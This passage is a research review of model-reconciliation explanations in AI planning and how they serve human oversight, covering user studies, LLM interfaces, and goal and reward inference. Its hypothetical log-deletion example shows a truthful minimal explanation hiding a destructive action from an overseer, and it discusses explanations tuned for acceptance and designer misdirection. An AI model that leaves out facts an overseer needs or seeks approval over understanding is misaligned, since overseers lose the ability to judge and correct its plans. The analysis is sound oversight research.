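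Under these rules, players gave up few points by asking for an explanation. A right answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, so an explanation made up for the lost points if it raised the chance of a right answer by about 7 percentage points. A player who asked for an explanation on every map and judged every plan correctly would have scored 540 points, enough for the full bonus.

On six of the maps, every player saw the robot's optimal plan. Those who asked for an explanation received an MCE, a model patch or a plan patch, chosen at random. On the other six maps, some players instead saw an explicable plan, which was optimal on their own map, or a "balanced" plan, which was less efficient for the robot than its optimal plan but needed less explaining.

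Chakraborti and colleagues report that players who asked for an explanation were "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice". They chart the results for each type of explanation but don't give percentages in the text. The correct answer depended on the explanation. After an MCE or a model patch, it was always "optimal", so a player who simply assumed that the robot was right would have answered correctly every time.

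Plan patches are a better test of whether people were following the explanations. On some maps (the paper gives the number as four in one place and five in another), the plan patch showed that the route worked but not that it was the best. Players generally concluded only that the route worked, which was the correct response. This suggests they read the explanations closely enough to notice when one was incomplete, a useful skill in an overseer.

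The accuracy results cover only players who asked for an explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues, who report the same two studies in their 2021 journal article, say that players who didn't ask may have imagined the building differently from how it appeared on the screen. Excluding them makes sense in a test of the theory, which assumes that the person's model is known. But it leaves the study without a comparison group of people who received no explanation, so it cannot show how much the explanations improved anyone's judgement.

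The journal article has no new participants, though it mentions later studies of related methods in warehouse, logistics and travel settings. Five of the eight hypotheses it lists for the two studies held. Two failed, both about people's willingness to be brief without being asked. Results were mixed for the remaining hypothesis, that nobody would ask for an explanation of an explicable plan.

### Trust in a robot that is always right

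After the game, players rated five statements about the robot on a five-point scale. Most agreed that the robot's explanations were helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in it had grown during the study.

This trust was warranted, since the robot's plans all worked and its explanations were all true. But a less reliable robot with equally clear explanations might have received the same ratings. Testing this would require a study with a robot that sometimes proposes bad plans, to see whether people trust it less. The players could also check the robot's routes themselves once their maps were correct, which is rarely possible when an overseer cannot fully evaluate a system's work.

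The explicable plans were the closest thing to bad plans in the study. They were far worse than the robot's best plans but looked optimal on the player's map. A player who asked about one therefore received an empty explanation and never learned that the robot had a better route.

### When people ask for an explanation

In theory, a person should ask for an explanation whenever a plan looks worse than some alternative, and never when it looks optimal. The players asked for one in roughly a third of cases where the plan was optimal on their own map, and didn't ask in roughly 40% of cases where it looked suboptimal.

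Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the unnecessary questions partly to the threat of a large penalty in the game, which made players cautious. They also note that people are not perfect planners, so a player may see the best route on the map without being sure it is the best, and asking for an explanation is an easy way to check. They conclude that a system should consider how hard a plan is for a person to analyse, as well as how many facts the explanation contains.

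The questions players didn't ask are more worrying for oversight. The researchers attributed these omissions mostly to limits on people's reasoning and saw no sign that players stopped asking as their trust grew. Some players may have accepted a longer route without noticing the shorter one on their own map. If a system explains itself only on request, people will accept plans like these without an explanation. The maps were simple, and people would presumably miss more in a large piece of software.

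People also differed a great deal in how often they asked. In the 2018 version of their paper, Chakraborti and colleagues report that players seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other, with fewer people in between. The average rate of asking may therefore describe very few of them. The comparison in that version uses 382 plans that needed explaining, 25 balanced plans and 40 explicable ones. But 27 people judging 12 maps each make only 324 judgements, so the counts must include something else, and the percentages are best treated as approximate.

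### What a shorter explanation costs

The 2018 version also measures the trade-off between explaining a plan and choosing one that needs less explanation. The averages come from 124 plans with minimal explanations and from the same 25 balanced and 40 explicable plans.

| Type of plan | Average updates in explanation | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
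| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 |

The first fact is by far the most valuable. A robot that can tell the commander one fact lowers cost by 7.5 units compared with a robot that has to do exactly what the commander expects. Telling the commander another 1.5 facts lowers it by only 3 more units.

These averages give a sense of scale to the formula from *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, which adds the length of the explanation to α times the extra cost of the plan. With 5.5 as the lowest possible cost, the optimal plan scores 2.5, the balanced plan 1 + 3α and the explicable plan 10.5α. The planner picks the lowest score:

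- If α is below about 0.13, it does what the commander expects and explains nothing.
- If α is between about 0.13 and 0.5, it chooses the balanced plan and explains one fact.
- If α is above 0.5, it chooses its own best plan and explains it in full.

The averages come from different sets of plans, so these thresholds are only a rough guide. They show that explaining can be worthwhile even when demands on the commander's attention are weighted heavily. At α = 0.2, for example, one more fact counts the same as five units of plan cost, and the planner still explains something.

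Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a system could learn the right α for each person from how often that person asks for explanations. This would be risky with an overseer, because someone who seldom asks may not want explanations or may not be noticing the plans that need them. If the system assumed that people who seldom ask don't want explanations, it would explain less to the overseers who miss those plans and need more information.

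### Which facts people prefer to hear

When several explanations tie for shortest, the theory gives no reason to prefer one of them. Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in the two-page report *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, studied whether people have a preference. The study used plans for transporting cargo, and explanations could correct different parts of a person's model, such as the current state of the world, the goal or the effects of an action. People preferred explanations about the effects of actions.

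In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues cite this result as a reason to study how a system should choose between competing explanations. A system could simply use the preference to break ties, but that wouldn't always help. The Fetch robot's plan, for example, has only one MCE. A system that gave effects a lower weight in the search could even choose a longer explanation because people prefer it.

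For oversight, though, how people use an explanation matters more than which kind they prefer. Zahedi and colleagues studied how important people consider different kinds of facts. An overseer might prefer hearing about effects but still judge a plan more accurately after hearing about a precondition, particularly if the danger is that the plan will fail halfway through.

### Language models as the interface

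More recent studies use language models to put a planner's explanations into words. In the largest, Fouilhé and colleagues compared a language-model interface with fixed templates. Their study concerns conflicts between goals, not mistaken beliefs about the system, so it tests a method related to reconciliation. But it measured how well people could plan for themselves, whereas the search-and-rescue game scored their judgements of the robot's plans.

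Participants planned an afternoon for a parent and two children. The afternoon was too short for all the activities, which were worth different numbers of points. In a small example, taking the children to a match is worth 3 points, cooking dinner 2 and shopping 1. The match and the dinner both take up the evening, so the best choice is the match and shopping. An explanation lists goals that cannot all be achieved together, or goals that the person could drop to resolve the conflict. The real task had 19 goals, 224 such conflicts and a maximum score of 27. Participants had 15 minutes.

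The researchers recruited 131 people online and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 65 people in the template group chose from a list of set questions and received answers in a standard form. The 66 in the other group could type any question or click on one that a language model suggested. The language model passed questions to the planning software and rephrased the results. It had no information about how many points each activity was worth, so it could explain conflicts but couldn't recommend a plan. The study used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, and a newer one might do better.

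| | Language model | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score (out of 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum score | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average time on the task | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Average questions asked | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The two groups had similar average scores, and the difference was not statistically significant. Given how much individual scores varied, the true effect of the language model could plausibly be anywhere from about one point worse to two points better. The language-model group asked half as many questions, but one typed question could trigger several queries to the planning software, and the group averaged about 42 queries per person. For example, when a participant asked "Can I add any other goals?", the software checked each remaining goal in turn.

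Participants with the language model rated the explanation interface as significantly more helpful, even though their plans were no better. Helpfulness ratings are therefore weak evidence that an explanation has improved someone's decisions. The same limitation applies to the search-and-rescue results, where the evidence on helpfulness and trust comes from ratings.

Within the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33. The template group showed no clear relationship. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the language model helps people who engage with it. But the researchers only assigned people to an interface and didn't control how many questions they asked, so more motivated or able participants may have both asked more and scored higher. The correlation also accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in scores.

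The researchers checked 100 of the typed or clicked questions by hand and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. Most of the errors led it to ask for an unnecessary clarification or to answer without consulting the planning software. The researchers did not measure whether the model summarized the software's answers accurately. An overseer would need to know this, because a true explanation from the software is of little use if the language model misstates it. The study also used a single planning problem, and its participants were not professional planners, who might ask harder questions.

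### Adapting explanations to the reader

A reconciling explanation depends on what a person believes, whereas Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, adapt how an explanation is written. Their system, COMPASS, instructs a language model to explain a plan in more or less detail, in a formal or casual tone, and as a paragraph, a list or bullet points. It chooses among these based on the person's profile (AI expert, expert in a field such as finance, or non-expert) and an estimate of their attention and understanding.

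COMPASS cannot observe attention or understanding directly, so it assigns probabilities to their possible levels and picks the explanation style with the highest expected acceptance. It updates its choices for each user profile as people with that profile accept or reject explanations. It aims for acceptance, which is not the same as understanding the plan. A system trained this way could learn to make explanations of good and bad plans equally easy to accept.

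In the main user study, 32 people (15 AI experts, 4 finance or management experts and 13 non-experts) read explanations of a construction plan and a farming plan. They rated the detail, tone and format of each explanation from 1 to 5, chose the style they would prefer, and then rated a second version in that style. Across the three ratings, the changes for the construction plan were as follows:

| Group | Ratings that rose | Unchanged | Ratings that fell |
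|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 21 | 14 | 10 |
| Non-experts | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| Finance or management experts | 3 | 2 | 7 |

Even when people chose the style themselves, nearly a third of the ratings fell. The results for the farming plan were somewhat better, with 45 of 96 ratings rising and 23 falling. No group received a second explanation in an unrelated style, so some of the improvement may have come from reading about the same plan twice. The study also left out the automatic part of COMPASS, because participants stated their preferences directly. Vázquez and colleagues demonstrated automatic adaptation only in a worked scenario, and they assume that other software can estimate a person's attention.

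People often didn't perceive the style that the system intended. Of the 19 participants who received a detailed explanation of the construction plan, 12 described it as a summary. In a separate survey, five computer scientists read all 72 explanations and guessed the intended audience of each. They were right 49.8% of the time for construction and 62.4% for farming, compared with 33% for random guesses among the three profiles. They were least accurate on explanations for non-experts, identifying 37% correctly for construction and 23% for farming. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that technical terms from the planner, such as "Pareto optimality", made explanations for every audience seem written for specialists.

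Most participants said that the second explanation helped them understand the plan better. Nearly all of the four finance or management experts rated it 4 out of 5 for this, although their ratings of its style had mostly fallen for the construction plan. These ratings are participants' own estimates of their understanding, and nobody asked them to predict what the plan would do, find a mistake in it or choose between it and an alternative.

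## What changes when overseer and system differ in goals as well as beliefs?

In the search-and-rescue studies, the robot and the commander had the same goal and disagreed only about where the rubble was, so correcting the commander's map resolved the disagreement. But an overseer and a system can also differ over what a plan should achieve. In that case, true facts about the system may fully explain its plan without giving the overseer a reason to accept it.

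The 2017 method treats "the goal includes f" as one more fact to add or remove, like a precondition. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a plan might puzzle someone who doesn't know the planner's actual goal. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* lists a change in goals among the ways the robot's model can come to differ from the commander's. But neither the 2017 experiments nor the search-and-rescue studies tested an explanation that corrects a belief about the goal.

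### Three sets of goals

The agent has a goal, and the overseer has both a belief about that goal and goals of their own. A goal update makes the overseer's belief match the agent's actual goal but doesn't change what the overseer wants.

If the coding agent that proposed to rewrite a working function explains that the billing software would break without the rewrite, the overseer has a reason to approve, because both want the billing software to work. But the agent might instead want the rewrite because its goal includes making the code run faster, which the overseer never asked for. Telling the overseer this would be honest and would explain the plan. An overseer who doesn't care about speed would still see needless risk, though, and would now also know that the agent is pursuing an extra goal.

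Planning research usually assumes that the agent's model describes the task correctly, as *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* states. If the agent is right that a door is locked, the person should believe it too. But if the agent is right about its own goal, the person should change only their belief about what the agent is aiming at, because the agent's model can't settle whether it ought to have that goal.

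The overseer's own goals appear in the planning literature, but mostly outside the theory of explanation. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* defines a joint plan for a person and a robot as one that achieves both the robot's goals and the goals the robot believes the person has. Its definition of an explanation requires only that the robot's plan be optimal in the person's picture of the robot. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan and colleagues give a goal each to the robot, the person and the person's picture of the robot. But they treat the person mainly as an observer, so most of their methods use only the person's picture of the robot.

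### The deleted logs

A hypothetical example shows what can go wrong. An agent can finish a task with a quick action, which has a cost of 1 and deletes the system's logs, or a careful action, which has a cost of 3 and keeps them. The agent's only goal is to finish, so its optimal plan is the quick action. The overseer wants the logs kept and believes the agent does too, but doesn't know that the quick action deletes them.

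The two models differ in two facts:

- N: keeping the logs is not one of the agent's goals.
- D: the quick action deletes the logs.

There are four possible explanations.

| Facts the overseer learns | The quick action in the overseer's model | Optimal there? | Verdict under the overseer's own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | achieves the goal, costs 1 | yes | approve |
| N | achieves the goal, costs 1 | yes | approve |
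| D | fails, because it destroys logs that the goal requires | no | reject |
| N and D | achieves the goal, costs 1 | yes | reject |

The quick action already looks optimal before any explanation, so the MCE is empty. The empty explanation is not monotonic, because the plan would fail in the overseer's model if the overseer learned D. Adding N solves this, because an overseer who believes that the agent only wants to finish will see the quick action as the agent's best plan whether or not it deletes the logs. The MME is therefore N alone. The overseer learns that the agent isn't trying to keep the logs, but still thinks the quick action happens to keep them, and may well approve it.

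Of the explanations that make the plan look optimal, only the model patch explanation reveals that the quick action deletes the logs. With that explanation, the overseer understands exactly why the agent chose the quick action, and rejects it. A plan patch would also reveal the deletion, because the quick action is in the plan, but it is not a reliable safeguard. If the overseer knew about the deletion but wrongly believed that a backup existed, a plan patch would not correct the mistake, because it leaves out facts about the starting state.

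An overseer who knows how MMEs work could infer from N that some unstated fact about the logs matters, because the search includes a fact only if the plan might otherwise stop looking optimal. Few overseers are likely to make this inference, and an MCE would give them no basis for it.

### Surprise is the wrong trigger

Under the 2017 theory, a system needs to explain a plan only when the plan surprises the overseer. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that people can be surprised by behaviour that isn't wrong, such as a toddler making an excellent chess move. The deleted logs are the reverse case, a harmful plan that surprises nobody, so the overseer doesn't ask about it and the system doesn't have to explain it.

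A system could instead speak up when it expects harm. Caglar's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems*, describes an assistant that does something similar for people carrying out their own plans. It watches a person act, estimates how likely their false beliefs are to make them fail, and looks for the smallest correction that would prevent the failure. In simulated tests on four planning domains, a version that considered possible outcomes of the person's next steps always intervened before a fatal mistake, while a simpler version often intervened too late. Looking ahead was slow with an optimal planner, averaging between about one minute and half an hour per problem, depending on the domain. The assistant measures failure against the person's goal, as the log example requires, but the person is the one acting and the assistant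 has no competing goal.

The search for a short explanation adds to the problem. It leaves out facts whose omission doesn't make the plan look worse for the agent's goal, and D can always be left out because it only counts against the plan. Even a perfectly truthful planner with no intention of hiding the deletion will omit it. And since every complete explanation makes the plan look optimal, the overseer cannot use completeness to decide when to reject a plan.

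### A test based on the overseer's verdict

An explanation meant for oversight should give the overseer whatever could change their decision. It meets this standard if learning the remaining facts would not change the decision the overseer makes based on their own goals.

To state this precisely, let Δ be the set of all true updates and E the updates in the explanation. The overseer judges the plan using the actions, costs and starting state in their updated model, but with their own goals in place of the agent's. V(E) is "approve" if the plan is optimal on these terms and "reject" otherwise. The explanation passes if

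V(E ∪ S) = V(E) for every S ⊆ Δ \ E

that is, if no selection S of the facts left out would reverse the verdict. The best explanation is the smallest one that passes. The overseer could also use a looser standard of approval, such as "achieves my goals at a cost of no more than 5", without changing the rest of the definition.

In the log example, the empty explanation and N both fail this test because an overseer given either one would approve the plan, then reject it after learning D. D passes because an overseer who knows about the deletion rejects the plan whatever they later learn about the agent's goal. So the criterion selects D, the one fact that both the MCE and the MME omit.

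The criterion gives different results from the existing theory only when the goals differ. If the agent's goal, the overseer's belief about it and the overseer's own goals are all the same, an overseer who knows everything will approve the agent's optimal plan. An explanation then meets the criterion only if the plan looks optimal after every further update, which is the definition of monotonicity. The smallest such explanation is an MME. For the Fetch robot, the criterion gives the same two pairs of facts as before.

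A weaker version requires only that the overseer reach the verdict they would reach if they knew everything. With shared goals, this gives an MCE. It would take less computation, because the program can work out the fully informed verdict once and then look for the smallest explanation that produces it, while the stricter version has the same difficulty as the MME search. But under the weaker version, one more true fact could still reverse the overseer's decision.

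Reconciliation can accommodate a difference in goals. The 2020 survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* describes it as a process that ends when the system and the person agree on some chosen property of the decision. The original work chose optimality for the system's goal, but the property could instead be acceptability to the overseer. The two sides could then agree that a plan is unacceptable.

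The larger difficulty is that the program needs a description of the overseer's goals, which people seldom state in full. In the log example, a program without the information that the overseer cared about the logs would have no basis for mentioning them. The criterion also applies to only one plan at a time. It leaves out N, which doesn't change the verdict on the quick action but is an excellent reason not to let the agent handle the next task unsupervised. An overseer deciding how far to trust the agent needs both facts.

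The criterion also assumes that new facts change the overseer's verdict but not their goals. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives an example that challenges this assumption, a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe it barely affects their health. The paper leaves open whether an AI system should help them smoke or act on what they would want if they knew the truth. A third option is to explain the health effects and let them decide. But the explanation may change how much they value smoking, not just their opinion of one plan.

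### Six models instead of two

The 2017 theory uses two models, and neither contains the overseer's own goals. In 2022, Zahedi and colleagues proposed a framework that has three models each for the person and the agent, plus a true model of the task that neither side knows.

| | Held by the person | Held by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model of oneself | the person's own abilities, objectives and preferences | the agent's model |
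| Model of the other | the overseer's model | what the agent believes about the person's view of themselves |
| Model of the whole task | what the person thinks both sides can and should do | what the agent thinks both sides can and should do |

An overseer can believe that the agent has one goal and should have another. The bottom row captures this distinction, which the two-model theory cannot express. When the overseer in the log example learns N, their model of the agent changes, but their model of the task still requires the logs. The overseer learns from this mismatch that the agent is working on the wrong task.

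Zahedi and colleagues report that many existing methods rule out this mismatch by assuming that when a person's picture of an agent changes, their view of what the agent should be doing changes too. They argue that whether this happens depends on trust. A person with little trust may conclude that the agent has misunderstood the task, while a person with too much may accept information they should have questioned. An overseer who concludes that the agent has misunderstood the task will sometimes be right, so a system shouldn't treat that conclusion as a failed explanation.

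The framework doesn't include a method for choosing what to explain, but its classification of research shows where the gaps are. Zahedi and colleagues list 30 works in which information passes from an AI system to a person, and 23 of them change only the person's understanding of the system. Very few works of any kind let both sides correct each other, and most of those concern decision-support tools, where the person makes the final choice and can reject the system's explanation.

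### The designer's goals

Even a complete account of the agent's model may leave out the goal that matters most to the overseer. *Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025), also a chapter of the dissertation, considers the person who designed the agent and its surroundings. In its example, an operator has to get a robot to a flag, but the designer wants the operator to see advertisements. The designer therefore turns the robot to face left and places boxes that make the direct passage too narrow. The robot simply takes its shortest available route, which now runs past the ads.

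A reconciling explanation would be that the robot is wide and can move only through wide spaces. This is true and makes the route look optimal, but it draws attention away from why the passage is narrow, an effect Caglar and colleagues compare to misdirection. A model patch explanation wouldn't help here either, because the robot has no goal of showing ads and so its model doesn't contain one. The same could be true of a shopping assistant that really looks for the best match in a catalogue from which its owner has removed the cheaper products.

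Their solution adds two parts to the usual explanation. The first gives the overseer any further facts needed to see that every optimal plan in the present environment achieves the designer's goal. The second is a counterfactual that identifies something the designer controls that, if changed, would let the robot reach its own goal optimally without achieving the designer's. For instance, if the designer had not placed the boxes, the robot could have gone straight through. The counterfactual may not exist, because the original environment may already have served the designer's purpose.

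The method needs a guess at the designer's goal and a list of the facts the designer could have influenced. Caglar and colleagues expect an independent tool to supply the explanation, since a designer with something to hide is unlikely to build one. On standard planning problems, computing the full explanation took between 8 and 76 seconds on average, compared with less than half a second for a minimally complete explanation (MCE). The part of the explanation about the designer usually added only one fact.

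In a user study, Caglar and colleagues divided 120 people recruited online into three equal groups. One group received no explanation, another received an explanation of the robot, and the third received explanations of both the robot and the designer's goal. In six scenarios, the robot recommended a route with ads, and participants could accept it or choose another. Pay was fixed, and each ad took three or four seconds, so avoiding the ads saved time.

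In the scenarios with two routes, 55.8% of choices in the robot-explanation group avoided the ads, compared with 18.3% in the group that knew the designer's goal. In the scenarios that added a route the robot couldn't travel, the figures were 35% and 9.2%. The group that knew the designer's goal also trusted the designer most, at 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.71 for the robot-explanation group and 0.65 for the group without explanations.

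Participants' comments suggest that they understood the designer's goal and adopted it. One wrote that by choosing otherwise "you might be failing the brief". Caglar and colleagues conclude that the ads took up too little of participants' time to set the designer's goal against their own. The study also never told people to avoid ads, and the researchers who ran it were the designers, so going along with the designer may have seemed like the task. The result shows that disclosure alone may not prompt resistance, and that an overseer who is unsure what they are supposed to want may adopt the system's goal. It doesn't show that people will accept a hidden goal that really harms them.

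### Explanations that let people change the plan

An overseer who rejects a plan usually wants a different one. Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2017 that a person could respond to an explanation by negotiating a change to the robot's model, but their method changes only the person's model. The 2020 survey *Machine Reasoning Explainability* found no explanations in AI planning that told people how to change a result.

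Caglar fills this gap by combining a reconciling explanation with an "excuse", the planning term for a change to the task or the agent that would make some other plan possible or optimal. Suppose a robot leaves a room by door A when the user expected door B. The explanation is that door B is locked and the robot can't open locked doors. The excuse is that the robot would have used door B if it had been unlocked and the lights in the corridor beyond had been on. Even with both, the user may not know why the lights matter, so Caglar's "actionable reconciliation explanation" adds that the robot can't move in the dark.

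As before, the explanation E must make the agent's plan optimal in the overseer's model. The change ζ must then make the overseer's desired plan optimal in both models. Such a change may not exist, for example if nobody can alter the agent or its surroundings.

In one study, 90 participants watched videos of a robot arranging blocks and read its answer to a question about its behaviour. They rated how well they understood how to make the robot do the task their way. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.34 for reconciling explanations alone, 0.47 for excuses alone and 0.65 for the two combined. Satisfaction, trust and workload didn't differ significantly. Participants rated their own understanding but never tried to change what the robot did.

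The combined explanation has an advantage that Caglar doesn't discuss. Suppose the overseer in the log example asks why the agent didn't take the careful action, and can change only the agent's goal. They would get the careful action by adding "keep the logs" to that goal. But they will see the careful action as optimal under the new goal only if they know that the quick action deletes the logs. Otherwise, the quick action still seems to achieve the goal at a lower cost. The explanation must therefore include D. It must also include N, or the agent's original choice would make no sense. The overseer learns both facts and how to get the plan they want. An ordinary reconciling explanation would answer the same question by pointing out that the quick action has a lower cost, which the overseer already knew. With either explanation, the overseer has to ask about the careful action first, and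 in the example they have no reason to, because the quick one looks fine.

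## Can a system work out what people want from mistaken instructions and feedback?

A system needs some idea of what an overseer wants before it can pick out the facts that matter to them. People rarely spell out what they want, and instead give instructions, sketch plans, set targets and rate results. False beliefs about the system can distort all of these. For example, someone who thinks a robot can climb ladders will instruct it differently from someone who knows it can't.

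A system can also use model reconciliation in reverse, comparing its own model with the person's to work out what the person meant given what they wrongly believed. Researchers have proposed ways to do this for plans, rewards and ratings.

### An instruction that leaves something out

*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a person who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The person wants good tea leaves but doesn't say so. The nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard, and the robot's easiest plan is to use them.

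The stated goal, G^H, is that the tea is made. The true goal, G*, also requires good leaves. A stated goal is misaligned if the robot has at least one plan that achieves G^H but not G*. Misalignment therefore depends on the robot's situation as well as the wording. "Make tea" would be aligned in a kitchen with only good leaves.

People leave out whatever they can't imagine happening differently. For example, nobody who asks for tea specifies that it should contain water. Asking "Is that all you want?" therefore wouldn't help much, but people can usually say whether they care about a particular fact once someone mentions it.

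In the example, the person also suggests a plan: fetch a ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, so it can't follow the plan. But it can simulate the plan in the overseer's model, where it can climb, and see how things stand at the end. Everything the person wants should be true in that final state, or they wouldn't have suggested the plan. In symbols,

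G^H ⊆ G* ⊆ T(π^H, I^H, D^H)

where T is the state the person expects after the plan π^H, given their beliefs about the starting state (I^H) and the robot's actions (D^H).

Suppose the final state contains four facts: the tea is made, the leaves are good, the ladder is by the cupboard, and the robot has used the ladder. The person has asked for the tea, and each of the other three facts may or may not matter to them, so there are eight possible goals. Four of these include using the ladder, which the robot can't do. If the person says that using the ladder doesn't matter, and the robot can reach the good leaves another way, it can make good tea and leave the ladder by the cupboard. That satisfies all four remaining goals, so the robot doesn't need to find out which one the person has in mind.

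The same reasoning would help with the deleted logs. The overseer expects the quick action to finish the task and leave the logs intact. The careful action would do this, so the agent would choose it even though nobody told it that the logs matter. It would make the same choice for an overseer who didn't care about the logs and would have preferred the quick one, because the method tries to minimise questions, not effort.

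The upper limit on G* holds only if people reason correctly from their own beliefs. Someone who overlooks a consequence may suggest a plan that wouldn't give them what they want even if all their beliefs were true.

### Choosing what to ask

The query algorithm works as follows:

1. Check that the robot can achieve the stated goal. If it can't, stop.
2. Look for a plan that achieves every fact in the state the person expects. If there is one, use it and ask nothing.
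3. Otherwise, rank the facts by how useful an answer would be, and ask about the top one.
4. If the person wants that fact, add it to the goal. Stop if the robot can't achieve the enlarged goal.
5. If the person doesn't want it, drop it and look for a plan that achieves the goal so far plus every fact the robot hasn't asked about. Use that plan if there is one.
6. If the search hasn't ended, ask about the next fact.

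The ranking depends partly on how likely the person is to want each fact f, which the algorithm estimates from the cost of their plan:

p(f) ∝ exp(−β × |C(π^H) − C(π_f)|)

Here C(π^H) is the cost of the person's plan, and C(π_f) is the lowest cost, in the overseer's model, of achieving both the stated goal and f. A higher β means assuming that people choose efficient plans more consistently.

If every action costs 1, the ladder plan costs 5. Making tea with the nearest leaves would cost only 2, so the person probably wants something more than tea. Making tea with good leaves costs 5 in their model, which matches the plan. But making tea after climbing the ladder for no reason also costs 5, and the formula gives both facts the same probability. Costs can't show whether the person wants to climb the ladder or just needs it to reach the leaves.

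Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems. They removed one fact from each goal to create an incomplete instruction, and randomly deleted preconditions and effects to create the person's false beliefs. The answers came from the original goal, so no people took part.

| Domain | Facts it could ask about | Problems needing no questions | Average questions in the others |
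|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 3–8 | 0 of 5 | 2.6–7.3 |
| Driverlog | 21–26 | 4 of 5 | 14.1 |
| Elevators | 24–25 | 3 of 5 | 6.7 and 14.0 |
| Logistics | 12–13 | 2 of 5 | 9.8–10.8 |
| Rover | 42–69 | 4 of 5 | 29.3 |

In 13 problems, the robot could achieve everything the person expected, so it did not need to ask. In 11 of the other 12, it asked about more than half of the possible facts. Most of the benefit therefore came from simulating the person's plan rather than from the ranking. In the tea example, the algorithm asked an average of 4.2 questions over ten runs, with a maximum of eight. If there were eight facts to ask about, asking in random order until it asked about the ladder would have taken 4.5 questions on average.

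The preprint assumed that a robot able to make several facts true separately could also make them true together. The conference version, *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), drops this assumption and reports the same results.

### When no acceptable reward works

Developers often specify a task with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. The agent then looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the highest total reward. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) treat a reward function as a person's attempt to produce behaviour the person already has in mind.

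An expectation set describes that behaviour. Each expectation limits how often the agent visits certain states, with later visits counting for less. For example, "never enter the puddle" requires a frequency of zero, and "reach the exit" requires a frequency above zero.

An overseer accepts a reward function if, in their model, every policy they think the agent might choose would meet all their expectations. The reward is misspecified if, in the agent's model, at least one optimal policy breaks at least one of those expectations. So an overseer who reasons perfectly can still misspecify the reward if they are wrong about the agent or its surroundings.

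Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no reward the person would accept produces the behaviour they want. In their example, an agent can press one of two switches and can then do nothing more. The person wants the agent to end up in a safe state but thinks each switch does what the other does.

| | Switch A leads to | Switch B leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's model | safe state | unsafe state |
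| Agent's model | unsafe state | safe state |

There are three cases:

- If pressing A earns more, the person accepts the reward, and the agent presses A and ends up in the unsafe state.
- If pressing B earns more, the agent would end up safe, but the person expects the opposite and rejects the reward.
- If both earn the same, the agent may press either switch, so the reward doesn't guarantee safety in either model.

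The paper concludes that it makes no sense to look for a single "true" reward that suits both models. This is a criticism of inverse reward design, an earlier method that treats the stated reward as evidence of the reward the person intended. Unlike the reward, the expectation of ending up in the safe state carries over from one model to the other.

The proof depends on attaching rewards to actions. Since the agent can't act after pressing a switch, no reward can depend on where it ends up. If rewards could depend on the final state, a point for reaching the safe state would work in both models. Rewarding results is thus less vulnerable to this kind of false belief than rewarding steps, but only if people can recognise the result they want, which they often can't in scalable oversight.

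Telling the person that the switches are the other way round would also solve the problem, and a reconciling explanation would consist of that single fact.

### From a reward back to expectations

The paper also presents an algorithm for the case where people want the agent to reach some states and avoid others. It assumes that the agent knows the overseer's model and that the person expects optimal behaviour. If the person has accepted a reward, every optimal policy in their model must reach the states they want and avoid the ones they don't. The program uses this to work backwards:

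1. List the states that no optimal policy in the overseer's model visits. Any forbidden states must be on this list.
2. List the states that every optimal policy in that model visits. Any required states must be on this list.
3. In the agent's model, look for a policy that avoids all the possibly forbidden states and visits all the possibly required ones.
4. If there isn't one, find the policy that comes closest, ask the person about the states where it falls short, and try again.

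The algorithm uses linear programming, a standard way to find the best values for a set of quantities under linear constraints. The main quantities are x(s, a), which measure how often the agent takes action a in state s. In steps 3 and 4, the program minimises the sum of the shortfalls d, subject to

Σₐ x(s, a) = d(s) for each possibly forbidden state s

Σₐ x(s, a) + d(s) ≥ ε for each possibly required state s

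Further constraints ensure that x describes behaviour possible in the agent's model. A positive d marks a state to ask about. The number ε must be slightly above zero. The paper prints zero, but every policy would satisfy the condition if ε were zero.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes. In one, the robot can use a moving walkway that the person doesn't know about. The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to 14.3, and the average time from 3 seconds to nearly 4 minutes. The largest grids had more than 100 cells, so the program asked about only a small share of them. As before, the correct answers were already stored in the computer.

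A simplified version of inverse reward design took less than a second, but its policies broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. It could not ask questions, which explains at least part of the difference from the new method. Another method that asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. The new method guarantees that its policies break no expectations, but only if the person answers correctly and the agent's model of the person's beliefs is exact.

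### When the person's beliefs are uncertain

In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) relax the requirement that the system know exactly what the person believes. Their system needs only a set of possible models that includes the person's.

In their example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre. They may want to see the centre but have no reason to mention it, because every route they can imagine goes that way. The team uses the term "bottleneck" for a state that every successful route must pass through. If the metro avoids a bottleneck in the tourist's model, the system can't tell whether the tourist would mind skipping it.

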